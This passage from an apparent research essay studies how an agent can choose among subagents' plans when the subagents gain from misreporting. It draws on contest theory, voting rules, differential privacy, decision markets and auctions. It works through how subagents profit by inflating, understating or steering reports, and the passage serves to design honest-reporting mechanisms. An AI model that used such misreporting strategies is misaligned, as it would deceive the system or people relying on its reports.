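| Honest reports | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.467 |
| Prize of 0.1 for every subagent | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.476 |
| Prize of 0.2 for B's subagent, 0.1 for the others | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.464 |

In the second row, the subagents for A and B inflate their reports by about 0.12, and C's by 0.01. The agent chooses slightly better than it would with honest reports, but it could have gained as much by raising β itself, and it now overestimates the chosen plan's value by 0.11. In the third row, B's subagent inflates by 0.23 and A's by 0.11, so B's report is higher than A's. The agent therefore follows the subagent that most wants control. It loses little here only because B is nearly as good as A.

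Under the maximum rule, inflation can change the choice even when the prizes are equal, because the subagents randomise. Suppose only A and C compete, with values of 0.50 and 0.30 and with b = κ = 1. C's subagent has to overstate by more than 0.20 to overtake A, even if A's subagent is honest. In equilibrium, C's subagent reports honestly 36% of the time and otherwise inflates by between 0.20 and 1. A's subagent also inflates, to protect its lead. The agent chooses C in 37% of decisions, though it would never do so if both reports were honest. Softmax with β = 4 chooses C in only 31% of decisions, and the subagents inflate by 0.43, compared with an average of 0.47 under the maximum rule. Softmax can therefore both choose better and reduce exaggeration, even though the maximum rule is best when reports are honest.

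### The same problem in contest theory

Economists have studied this competition as a contest, in which parties spend resources to win a prize. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, had in mind wars, lawsuits, election campaigns and even sibling rivalry. Earlier models made the chance of winning depend on the ratio of the parties' efforts. A party that made no effort was then certain to lose to a rival that made any, so the models could never predict peace. Hirshleifer made the chance depend on the difference between efforts instead, and his formula for several parties is softmax with effort in place of the report.

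In his model, each unit of effort reduces a subagent's payoff by the same amount, whereas in the quadratic model the first small exaggeration reduces it by almost nothing. If each unit of inflation reduces the payoff by a fixed amount c, a subagent gains at most bβ/4 per unit in return, because the chance of selection never rises faster than β/4. Honesty is therefore the best policy when bβ ≤ 4c, whatever the other subagents report. Under the maximum rule, two subagents with equally good plans would still inflate for any positive prize, because an arbitrarily small exaggeration breaks the tie. Ngo's suspicion about the discontinuity is correct in this case, since smoothing the rule enough removes the incentive entirely, provided even small lies carry a real penalty.

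With larger prizes, a fixed cost per unit of effort can lead one party to make no effort at all. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, β is 0.04 and the prize is worth 400 to one party and 100 to the other. The first spends about 66 and wins 93% of the time, while the second spends nothing. If the two parties value the prize more nearly equally, there is no equilibrium without randomising. An extra unit of effort changes both parties' chances of winning by the same amount, so it cannot be exactly worth its cost to both when they value the prize differently. Hirshleifer notes that rising marginal costs, such as those of a quadratic penalty, can restore an equilibrium in which both make a definite effort.

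Hirshleifer left the randomised cases unsolved. *Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions* (Che and Gale, 2000) describes equilibria for every degree of sensitivity to effort, using a simpler rule in which the chance of winning rises linearly with the difference in effort until it reaches one. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) proves that a two-party contest under Hirshleifer's formula always has exactly one equilibrium. The party with the smaller prize makes no effort at least some of the time. In the type of equilibrium Ewerhart calls insurgency, the stronger party makes a fixed effort, and the weaker one usually makes either no effort or enough to exceed the stronger party's.

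That pattern would be awkward for an agent with subagents, because a subagent that had reported honestly in many decisions could still be following a strategy that includes an occasional large exaggeration. The pattern also doesn't require sophisticated subagents. Ewerhart shows that if each of two parties responds as well as it can to the other's past choices, how often they make each choice comes to match the equilibrium. He also proves that as sensitivity grows without limit, the parties' payoffs approach those under the maximum rule.

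Contest theory also shows that the maximum rule can act like a soft rule from a subagent's point of view. Suppose random errors enter two subagents' reports after they have decided how much to inflate. If the difference between those errors follows a logistic distribution, which resembles the normal, the maximum rule gives each subagent exactly the chance of winning that softmax would. A standard deviation of 0.18 in that difference corresponds to β = 10. The jump that Ngo describes is therefore sharpest when subagents can predict their rivals' reports closely. When they can't, the agent gets some of the incentive effects of a soft rule without choosing at random itself.

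### Averages and medians

So far, each plan has been valued only by the subagent that gains if it is chosen. An agent could instead have every subagent value every plan and then combine the reports, which limits how much any one subagent can help its preferred plan.

Taking the mean of the subagents' reports limits overstatement only weakly, because a more extreme report moves the mean further. Suppose ten subagents rate two plans between 0 and 1. Nine of them report 0.6 for the first plan and 0.5 for the second. The tenth wants the second plan to win, so it reports 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The means are then 0.54 and 0.55, so the second plan wins even though nine of the ten subagents rated the first higher. If all of them learn to report only zeros and ones, each plan's mean becomes the share of subagents that back it, and the agent can no longer tell how good any of them thinks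 the plan is.

An agent can also exaggerate by underrating a rival option. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) gives the example of a government that can afford two of three retraining programmes and asks each candidate to grade them. If it picks the pair with the highest total grade, a candidate may falsely rank their second choice last to help their first choice get picked.

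Using the median limits the effect of a single extreme report. In the example with ten subagents, the medians stay at 0.6 and 0.5 whatever the tenth reports. But a subagent can sometimes raise a median if its honest report is at or below it, or lower a median if its honest report is at or above it. Consider again the plan with reports of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, and its rival with 0.40, 0.45 and 0.62. The subagent that reported 0.62 can't raise the rival's median of 0.45, but either of the other two can raise it to 0.62 by reporting 0.80, which makes the rival win.

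With the median, no subagent can gain by misreporting in a narrower setting, where the agent chooses a point on a line and each subagent wants that point as close as possible to its own ideal. If three subagents want to spend 2, 5 and 9 units of a budget, the median is 5. The one that wants 9 can change the result only by reporting less than 5, which moves the result further from 9. Nissim and colleagues cite the same solution for choosing where to put a single public facility. Plans that differ in many ways do not usually lie on such a line.

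Changing how reports are combined would not solve the general problem. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that any rule that doesn't use chance and can produce three or more outcomes either makes one participant a dictator or sometimes rewards strategic reporting. Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* notes that the result covers rules in which voters grade the options as well as rules in which they rank them, so it applies to both means and medians.

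### Voting with chance

Letting chance affect the choice allows a few more truthful rules. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considered every rule that turns the voters' rankings into a probability for each option. One truthful rule is the random ballot, which draws one voter's ballot at random and adopts its first choice. A subagent's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then naming anything but its true favourite gives it a worse outcome. No subagent can therefore gain by misreporting, whatever it expects the others to do.

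Another truthful rule draws two plans at random and chooses between them by majority vote. A subagent's false ranking changes the result only if it reverses the subagent's preference between those two plans and the subagent's vote is decisive. The subagent then gets the plan it likes less.

Gibbard's theorem is that every truthful rule of this kind is a mixture of two types of rule. In the first, only one voter's ballot affects the result, and in the second, only two options, fixed in advance, can win. If there are at least three options and the rule must never choose one that everyone ranks below some other option, the only rules left are random ballots, possibly with unequal chances for different voters.

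Gibbard called such mixtures "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, illustrate the defect with 1,000 voters who each have a different first choice but share the same second choice. The random ballot never picks that second choice, although it may be by far the best compromise.

Barbera (1977) proved in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* that a rule which respects unanimous wishes and leaves little to chance is either open to manipulation or dictatorial. Dutta and colleagues give a simpler proof of Aanund Hylland's theorem that random ballots are the only truthful rules that always adopt a unanimous first choice, even if voters state how much they like each option. They found other truthful rules when voters cannot notice differences in value below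 some minimum size. But as that minimum shrinks to zero, any convergent sequence of such rules approaches a random ballot.

Truthful ballots are not enough to find the best plan, because they show which plan each subagent prefers rather than how much the plans are worth. If the subagents for A, B and C each most want their own plan to win, a random ballot picks each plan a third of the time, for an average value of 0.417. This average is no better than the one the agent gets when all three subagents report the maximum value.

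Drawing pairs at random does better in this example. If each subagent puts its own plan first and ranks the other two by true value, the subagent without a plan in the pair casts the deciding vote. A beats both rivals and B beats C, so the agent chooses A two-thirds of the time and B one-third of the time. The average value is 0.483, higher than honest reports yield under softmax with β = 10. But with ten plans, the draw includes the best one only a fifth of the time, so the method suits short lists of plans.

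### Making each report matter less

Another approach accepts some incentive to lie but tries to keep it small. McSherry and Talwar's *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* does this with differential privacy, an idea from research on protecting personal data. A procedure is differentially private if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where ε is a small number. The result therefore reveals little about any one person. McSherry and Talwar saw that the same bound also limits what anyone can gain by lying.

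Their general-purpose method, the exponential mechanism, is softmax applied to a score that depends on everyone's reports. Suppose m subagents each rate every plan between 0 and 1, and the agent applies softmax to the mean ratings. One subagent can change any mean by at most 1/m. This changes the softmax numerator and denominator by a factor of at most e^(β/m) each, so no plan's probability changes by more than a factor of e^ε, with ε = 2β/m.

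The step from there to honesty is short, and Roth (2017), in lecture notes titled *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, sets it out. If a subagent values every outcome between 0 and 1, then

expected value if honest ≥ e^(−ε) × (expected value if lying) ≥ (expected value if lying) − ε

A subagent can therefore gain at most 2β/m by lying. With β = 10, this limit is 0.2 for 100 subagents and 0.02 for 1,000. If a single subagent determines the score, the limit is 20, which has no effect because the gain can never exceed 1. The protection comes from having many subagents rate each plan. It also extends to groups, since k colluding subagents can change the probabilities by a factor of at most e^(kε).

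With enough subagents, the agent can choose sharply and still give each subagent little incentive to overstate. For n plans, the average loss is at most log(n)/β. Suppose the agent has ten plans and wants no subagent to be able to gain more than 0.1 by overstating. With 100 subagents, it has to keep β at 5 or less, and at β = 5 the average loss is at most 0.46. With 1,000 subagents, it can set β to 50, which lowers that limit to 0.046.

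Roth's example is a seller who sets one price for a digital good after hearing what each buyer would pay. The price that maximises revenue always equals some buyer's offer, so that buyer has a strong reason to offer less. Choosing the price by softmax almost removes that reason, and the revenue lost grows only with the logarithm of the number of buyers.

Nissim and colleagues object that the guarantee gives honesty no special advantage. If no report changes a subagent's prospects by more than ε, then every report, including a lie, is approximately the best one. They add that a lie can still be slightly better than the truth, and that the result can be worse for whoever runs the mechanism. The worry applies to subagents because the effects of many lies add up. If 1,000 subagents each gain a little by giving their favourite plan 1 and all other plans 0, the agent ends up choosing by how many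 subagents rank each plan first.

Their own remedy combines the exponential mechanism with a rare penalty for lying. In the retraining example, the government usually chooses a pair of programmes with a probability that rises with total welfare. Occasionally it picks a pair at random and assigns each candidate to whichever of the two that candidate claimed to prefer, so a candidate who lied may end up in the wrong programme. If the random picks are frequent enough for this risk to outweigh the small gain from lying, each candidate does strictly better by being honest, and the loss from the random picks shrinks towards zero as the number of participants grows.

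The remedy works only if participants have something of their own to lose. A candidate has to attend the programme, but a subagent that only wants its plan chosen makes no later choice that the agent could hold it to.

### Smoothness against closeness to the maximum

When only a few subagents report, the agent has to limit inflation through the shape of the selection rule. With the quadratic penalty, a subagent inflates its report by b/(2κ) times the rate at which its chance of selection rises with that report. A rule with a gentler slope therefore produces less inflation, but it also picks inferior plans more often.

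For two plans, the trade-off has an exact limit. Let L be the most that a rule can lose on average compared with always taking the higher report, and let s be the steepest rate at which a plan's chance of being picked rises with its lead in the reports. The rule picks each plan half the time when the reports are equal, so when they differ by g, it picks the plan with the higher report with probability at most 1/2 + sg. The average loss is then at least g(1/2 − sg). This bound is largest at g = 1/(4s), where it equals 1/(16s), so s must be at least 1/(16L).

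A straight-line rule reaches that limit. The better plan's chance of being chosen rises evenly from 1/2 when the reports are equal to 1 when they differ by 8L, and stays at 1 for larger differences. Che and Gale studied this rule as a contest, and it is also the two-plan case of the piecewise linear rule that Epasto and colleagues constructed. Softmax with the same maximum loss has a steepest slope of 0.070/L, compared with 0.0625/L for the straight line. With b = κ = 1 and L = 0.1, the largest possible inflation is 0.31 under the straight-line rule and 0.35 under softmax. Halving L doubles both figures.

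With more plans, the comparison depends on how the agent measures sensitivity. Epasto and colleagues proved that softmax is close to the best possible when sensitivity means the ratio by which a probability can change, as it does in differential privacy. If it means the absolute change in the probabilities, the sensitivity of softmax has to grow with the logarithm of the number of plans to keep the same average loss. The piecewise linear rule avoids this growth when one report changes at a time. But their bounds guarantee it an advantage only above about 3,000 plans, so an agent with a short list gives up little by using softmax.

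Changing the slope does not affect b, the prize for winning, or κ, the penalty for exaggerating. An agent that can charge its subagents for what they claim can change both, and suitable payments lead subagents to report exactly truthfully even under softmax.

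## Theory: paying subagents for accurate forecasts

A proper scoring rule works for a weather forecaster because the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. But a subagent's report helps decide which plan the agent carries out, and the agent can score forecasts about that plan only. A subagent can therefore lie without penalty about a plan the agent will never try, and it may gain by steering the agent towards a plan on which it expects a better score. This can happen even if the subagent has no interest in control, so the analysis starts with a subagent that cares only about its payment and estimates the value of every plan, not just one of its own.

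### Talking down the better plan

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, recounts an example that Othman and Sandholm published in 2010. Two plans succeed with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and the agent picks the one with the higher reported probability. It pays a single subagent by the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the subagent gave to what then happened. If the subagent is honest, the agent picks the better plan and the expected score is

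0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.5 × log 0.5 = −0.69

If the subagent instead reports 0.2 for the better plan, the agent picks the other one, and the expected score is

0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75 = −0.56

The subagent gains because the worse plan is easier to predict. It lies by understating the better plan's chances, whereas Ngo worried about overstating. It could also make the worse plan win by overstating that plan's chances as 0.51, but the agent would then score the false forecast, for an expected score of −0.70, slightly below the expected score for honesty.

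Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem extends beyond the log score. Under the maximum rule, no score that treats all outcomes alike can make a lone forecaster strictly prefer honesty about the chosen plan without also giving it a reason to lie about the others.

A score that favours good outcomes can do this. Othman and Sandholm found one for plans that either succeed or fail, and Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, extended it to plans with any number of outcomes. If the subagent reports r for the chosen plan and the plan then yields a reward of R, the agent pays 2rR − r². For a plan with true value μ, the expected payment is

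2rμ − r² = μ² − (r − μ)²

A subagent that is honest about the chosen plan earns μ², so if values are never negative, it wants the agent to choose the best plan. In the example, the subagent earns 0.25 by being honest and only 0.0625 by understating the better plan's value.

This solution fails if each subagent reports on its own plan alone. Suppose A's subagent reports 0.50 and B's subagent knows that B is worth 0.45. B's subagent loses and earns nothing if it reports honestly, but it wins and earns about 0.20 on average if it reports 0.51. York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021), in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, describe the same incentive to exaggerate in lending. A lender makes a loan if a recommender puts the chance of repayment above 0.6, and pays the recommender a quadratic score only on loans it makes. A recommender who believes the chance is 0.5 earns nothing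 by reporting 0.5, but expects to earn 0.48 by reporting slightly more than 0.6.

So whether subagents overstate or understate depends partly on what the agent pays them for plans it doesn't try. York and colleagues consider paying the recommender for rejected loans too. In this example, a payment of 0.52, the amount an honest recommender would expect at the threshold, removes the gain from overstating.

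### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999 as a way for several experts to advise on one choice. The experts take turns revising a public forecast for each action, and the decision-maker acts on the final forecasts. Each expert's pay depends on how much their revision improved the forecast for the chosen action. Hanson suggested cancelling all bets on the other actions.

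*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which paying for accurate forecasts rewards a lie. A company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market's forecast is a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because only the solar forecast has improved. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar and the expert expects to earn 2/9 under a quadratic score. The lie lowers the company's chance of a profit from 2/5 to 1/3.

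Softening the choice does not by itself remove the incentive to lie. With the same two plans, worth 0.5 and 0.25, the plain log score and softmax at β = 10, the subagent does best by reporting about 0.06 for the better plan and 0.35 for the worse one. Its expected score is then −0.63, compared with −0.68 for honest reports, and the agent picks the worse plan 95% of the time. Softmax reduces the gain from lying from 0.13 to 0.05, but the subagent now has a reason to overstate the worse plan as well as understate the better one.

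### Why every plan needs a chance

An earlier paper by Chen, Kash and colleagues, *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, proved that a decision market can make honesty strictly best for every forecast if and only if its choice rule has full support. This result concerns an expert's pay for one forecast at a time, so an expert who trades repeatedly might still mislead others to profit from correcting them later.

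To see why full support is necessary, suppose the agent will never choose plan C. Two subagents that disagree only about C then have the same expected pay for any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, so it can't be the honest report of both.

To see why it is sufficient, let the agent choose plan a with probability pₐ, and let sₐ be the expected score for a subagent's forecast about that plan. If the agent divides the score by pₐ before paying it, the subagent's expected pay is

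Σ pₐ × (sₐ/pₐ) = Σ sₐ

The choice probabilities cancel, so the subagent expects to earn as much as if the agent tried every plan once and scored every forecast. It therefore gains nothing by steering the choice. In the example with two plans, the subagent now expects to earn a total of −0.69 − 0.56 = −1.26 (the terms are rounded) if it forecasts honestly. Reporting 0.2 for the better plan lowers this to −1.48, because the agent might try that plan and score the false forecast.

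Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will neglect questions that the assistant is unlikely to grade, unless those questions count for proportionally more when the assistant does grade them.

The agent has to carry out bad plans occasionally, and the payments for those plans become very large. The table shows the trade-off for the same two plans under softmax.

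| Sharpness | Chance of the worse plan | Average loss of true value | Factor applied to the worse plan's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | 7.6% | 0.019 | 13 |
| β = 20 | 0.67% | 0.0017 | 149 |
| β = 30 | 0.055% | 0.00014 | 1,809 |

The expected payment is the same in every row, but its variance grows with the factor in the last column. Chen and colleagues show that the decision-maker's largest possible payment has no upper limit if an action's probability can come arbitrarily close to zero. Since expected payments don't depend on the choice rule, they advise giving the best action as much probability as the worst-case budget allows. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) proposes insurance that would pass this risk to a third party. In *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021), experts trade securities instead of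 receiving scores, which leaves their expected payoffs unchanged but can change how much the actual payoffs vary. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), simulated learners train on such weighted scores.

Hudson doubts that people can use the method in practice. A human decision-maker often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action, even with a very small probability, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they will act. In machine learning, very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

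The theorem requires full support but not smoothness. Suppose an agent takes the plan with the highest report 99% of the time and otherwise picks from all the plans at random. Its choice probabilities still jump when one report overtakes another, but weighted scores make honesty strictly best. The piecewise linear rule of Epasto and colleagues has no such jump, but it gives some plans no chance of being chosen, so no scoring rule can make honesty strictly best under it. Therefore, when subagents care only about their scores, removing the discontinuity that concerned Ngo is neither necessary nor sufficient to make honesty strictly best.

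### Subagents that also want control

Weighted scores can supply the penalty that the previous section's analysis of inflation assumed. Suppose the agent charges a subagent λ times the squared gap between its report and the reward, divided by the chosen plan's probability. If the subagent inflates its report by x, its expected charge rises by λx², however likely the agent is to choose the plan. This is the quadratic penalty κx² with κ = λ, but the agent now sets its size. Under softmax with β = 10 and a prize of 1 for winning, inflation is at most 0.125 when λ = 10 and at most 0.0125 when λ = 100. By raising λ, the agent can make inflation as small as it likes, but the possible charges grow too, and some inflation always remains if the prize is positive.

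*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies forecasters who have a stake in the decision. In its example, a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony asks a forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor chooses the hall. Boutilier proves that the mayor gets honest forecasts if she pays a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from whichever decision she makes. No other form of payment guarantees honesty. The mayor can see whether it rained whichever venue she chooses, so this example avoids the problem of unseen outcomes.

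For a subagent that gains b when its plan wins, the equivalent is to charge it b whenever the agent carries out that plan, which requires the agent to know b. Boutilier shows that if the decision-maker knows each benefit to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying. If every estimate is at the same point in its range, such as the bottom, the limit is δ. The payment can also be designed so that an expert with so little to gain will misreport only slightly. Such small lies do limited damage because they change the decision only when the decision-maker was nearly indifferent.

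The two charges work better together than alone. If the agent charges a subagent 0.9 for winning a prize of 1, only 0.1 of the prize is left to motivate inflation. With β = 10 and λ = 10, this lowers the limit on inflation from 0.125 to 0.0125.

An expert may prefer to say nothing if it expects the decision-maker to do what the expert wants anyway. To prevent this, the decision-maker may have to offer a payment as large as the biggest difference in the expert's benefit between any two decisions. Boutilier therefore recommends experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are close to the decision-maker's. He mentions softmax only as a partial remedy.

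### Paying for something other than the plan's outcome

An agent that doesn't want to take bad plans at random can ask for a recommendation instead of forecasts. In Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), an expert recommends an action and receives a fixed share of the reward that follows. The expert therefore wants the reward to be as large as possible, so the decision-maker can always follow the advice.

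A subagent that also wants control will recommend the better plan only if its share of the reward is large enough. Suppose it gains 0.01 if the agent picks plan B, worth 0.45, instead of plan A, worth 0.50. It recommends A only if its share is more than 20%, because 20% of the extra 0.05 is 0.01. The agent must also be able to measure the reward, and Hudson points out that people often find it difficult to specify what they value. An outcome could also change the decision-maker's values or ability to report honestly. The method gives the agent less information than forecasts would. It is also designed for one adviser, and Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) say in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that how to pay several who disagree is an open question.

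Wang and Pfeiffer's own solution is to score forecasts of something that the agent will observe whatever it chooses. In their example, a company's manager is choosing between two product lines and has private evidence about one of them. In their simulations, this evidence is favourable with probability 2/3 if the product would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. The experts forecast whether the evidence is favourable, rather than whether the product would succeed. An expert who thinks the product has a 50% chance of success should forecast favourable evidence with probability 0.50, and one who thinks it has a 25% chance should forecast 0.42. The manager can convert these forecasts back into chances of success, always pick the product with the highest chance, and still score the experts against the evidence.

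The evidence is a noisy stand-in for success, so the incentive is weaker. Misstating a product's chance of success by x changes the forecast of the evidence by only x/3, so the expected quadratic penalty is x²/9 instead of x². The manager's evidence must also be independent of the experts' evidence, given the product's true quality. A manager with no evidence can recruit one expert as an adviser, pay that expert a share of the profit and use the adviser's evidence, or she can score two experts against each other, with a penalty for agreeing blindly. Both variants fail if the experts collude. In every version, a subagent with a stake in the decision could still gain by lying.

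York and colleagues keep the lender's choice deterministic by having all the recommenders report at once. In a decision market, the last expert to trade may know exactly which action will win. A recommender who can't see the other reports has to treat every loan as possible, so the choice has full support from their point of view, and a lie about any borrower might reduce their payment. The payments are designed to combine with this uncertainty to give recommenders a strict incentive to be honest. Subagents that can predict one another well would lack the necessary uncertainty.

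### Paying subagents to beat each other

Hudson keeps both the maximum rule and a score that treats outcomes alike, but uses at least two subagents and has each of them forecast every plan. Each receives its own score for the chosen plan minus the average score of the others:

pay = own score − average score of the others

These payments always add up to zero, so if everyone's score rises because the agent picks a more predictable plan, the increases cancel out. In Othman and Sandholm's example, two subagents with honest forecasts for the chosen plan each earn zero whichever plan the agent picks, so neither has a reason any more to favor the worse plan for its higher expected score.

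Hudson proves that this works even when the agent takes the highest report for each plan and picks the plan with the highest result, a rule that seems to invite exaggeration. Suppose two subagents know that plans A and B are worth 0.50 and 0.45, but one reports 0.55 for B, so the agent picks B. The other subagent can report the true 0.45 without affecting the choice, because the rule uses only the higher report. Under a squared penalty, the honest subagent then gains 0.01 on average and the one that exaggerated loses 0.01. In equilibrium, no subagent accepts an expected loss, because it could do at least as well as its rival by reporting the same values, so an overstated plan can't win.

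The rule also protects against understatement. Suppose both subagents report 0.2 for the plan that succeeds half the time, so the agent picks the one worth 0.25. If either subagent reports the true 0.5 instead, the agent switches to the better plan, and under the log score the honest subagent expects −0.69 against its rival's −0.92, for a gain of 0.22. Each subagent therefore has an incentive to stop understating the plan. In every equilibrium, the agent picks the best plan and all the subagents value that plan correctly, though they may misjudge other plans within limits.

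Hudson proves that any scheme with these properties must use a zero-sum score if it gives no outcome, plan or subagent special treatment, so such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. The choice rule is more flexible. With two subagents, the agent can average their reports for each plan, and with any number it can pick a subagent at random and follow that subagent's forecasts. Averaging the reports of three or more subagents can fail, because a single honest subagent may not move the mean enough to change the choice. If the agent wants strict honesty about several plans, it can randomise among those it finds acceptable and give the rest no chance, whereas the payments of Chen and colleagues require every plan to have some chance.

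All these proofs assume that every subagent knows the true probabilities. If subagents make honest errors, believing the most optimistic report worsens the optimizer's curse. Suppose two subagents honestly value ten equally good plans with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ. The highest of their twenty reports is 1.87σ too high on average, compared with 1.54σ for the highest of one subagent's ten reports. If the agent averages the two reports for each plan, the highest average is 1.09σ too high on average.

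Differences in knowledge can also bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose the agent averages two subagents' reports, and both correctly value A at 0.50. One knows that B is worth 0.45, but the other believes it is worth 0.54. If both report honestly, the mean for B is 0.495, so the agent picks A and neither subagent earns anything. If the better-informed subagent instead reports 0.48 for A, the mean for A drops to 0.49 and the agent picks B. Under a squared penalty, that subagent then earns 0.0081 on average at its rival's expense, and the agent loses 0.05. Hudson leaves differences in information to future work, although such lies did not become established in a toy experiment where forecasts differed. The theorems also assume that subagents have no stake in which plan is chosen.

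### Choosing a subagent by its track record

An agent could instead compare subagents' past forecasts with what happened and give control to the most accurate one. Forecasting contests choose winners this way, and the winner-take-all prize distorts the forecasts. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two people, the first of whom believes that an event has a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting anything above 0.9 would let her win if the event happens, raising her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate.

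Such contests can leave the best forecaster with no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can win only by reporting an extreme value. Strategic reporting also happens in practice. The winner of a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, said that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the basketball games, and searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

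Having many events does not always restore honesty. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a forecaster with a large lead should report less confidence than she has. Suppose she knows that each outcome she favours has a 90% chance, while her rivals know nothing and report 0.5. Under a quadratic score, she beats them by reporting 0.9 if more than 70% of the outcomes go her way, but by reporting 0.7 she needs only more than 60%. With 32 or more events, reporting 0.7 always gives her a better chance of winning than staying close to 0.9, though the difference is tiny because she almost always wins either way. Weak forecasters exaggerate for a chance at a lucky win. Two rivals stay roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough of the other's forecasts.

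Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best without using chance. They propose a lottery in which forecaster i, one of n, wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (score of i − average score of the others)

Scores run from 0 to 1. A forecaster's chance of winning rises linearly with their score, so under a proper scoring rule they maximise that chance by reporting honestly. In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster estimates her chance of winning at 50.5% if she is honest and 49.4% if she reports 0.95. The lottery is a weak test of skill, because with n forecasters no one's chance can exceed 2/n. Even a perfect forecaster among ten wins at most 20% of the time.

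Witkowski and colleagues identify the best forecaster more reliably by running one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows. But Frongillo and colleagues prove that the number of events needed grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters, so going from 10 to 1,000 forecasters requires about 300 times as many events.

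They reduce this to log n, or three times as many events in the same comparison, with a family of soft rules that includes softmax applied to total scores. No rule could do substantially better even if all the forecasters were honest. Under these rules, any report too far from a forecaster's belief gives a lower chance of winning than some other report, whatever the rivals do. The agent can make the permitted gap between report and belief small.

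The sharpness has to be low enough that one event changes the odds only slightly. In the contest with Alice, Bob and Charlie, softmax with a sharpness of 1 gives Alice a 35% chance of being chosen if she is honest and 31% if she reports 1. With a sharpness of 10, her chance is only 8% if she is honest and 26% if she reports 1. Over many events, softmax with a low sharpness can still select the best forecaster, because leads accumulate. If one forecaster scores 0.1 more per event than another, a sharpness of 0.1 makes the better one 2.7 times as likely to be chosen after 100 events, and about 22,000 times as likely after 1,000.

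Frongillo and colleagues extend the result to an agent that chooses a forecaster in every round. Over T rounds, the agent's average loss relative to following the best forecaster's true beliefs shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, even if forecasters plan ahead to maximise their influence across all rounds.

A softer rule therefore helps more in choosing a forecaster than in choosing a plan, because a subagent's report improves its chances as a forecaster only if the report proves accurate, while a higher report always improved a plan's chances. But these contests score every forecaster on every event. A subagent that forecasts only its own plan is scored only when the agent carries out that plan, so a subagent whose plan is rarely chosen has little chance to show that it was right.

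## Theory: making subagents pay what they promise

An agent can make subagents pay for the values they state by auctioning the right to act. Each subagent bids for its own plan, the agent carries out the plan with the highest bid, and the winning subagent receives the reward the plan earns. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) describes both formats and notes that the best one depends on what the seller wants, which for private sellers is usually a high price. The agent wants the best plan to win, and would also like the winning bid to forecast the plan's reward accurately.

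### What a subagent should bid

A subagent that wins a first-price auction by bidding x for a plan worth μ keeps μ − x on average. Bidding more than μ can only add wins that lose money. Bidding exactly μ earns nothing, so the subagent does best to bid less than μ, which auction theorists call shading. If plans A, B and C are worth 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30, and the subagents know all three values, A's subagent bids just over 0.45. The agent picks the best plan but expects about 0.45 from it and gets 0.50.

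Subagents that don't know their rivals' values have to guess how much to shade their bids. Suppose there are two, and each plan is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1. If the rival bids half of what its plan is worth, a subagent whose plan is worth μ wins with probability 2x when it bids x, so its expected profit is 2x(μ − x). That profit is largest at x = μ/2, so it is an equilibrium for both to bid half their plan's value. With n subagents, each bids (n − 1)/n of its plan's value, or 90% when there are ten. The agent can undo this shading because every subagent uses the same formula.

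When the subagents differ, the worse plan can win. Suppose one subagent's plans are worth between 0 and 0.5 and the other's between 0 and 1. The weaker subagent expects tough competition, so it bids closer to its plan's true value. In equilibrium, it bids 0.23 for a plan worth 0.40, while its rival bids only 0.20 for a plan worth 0.45.

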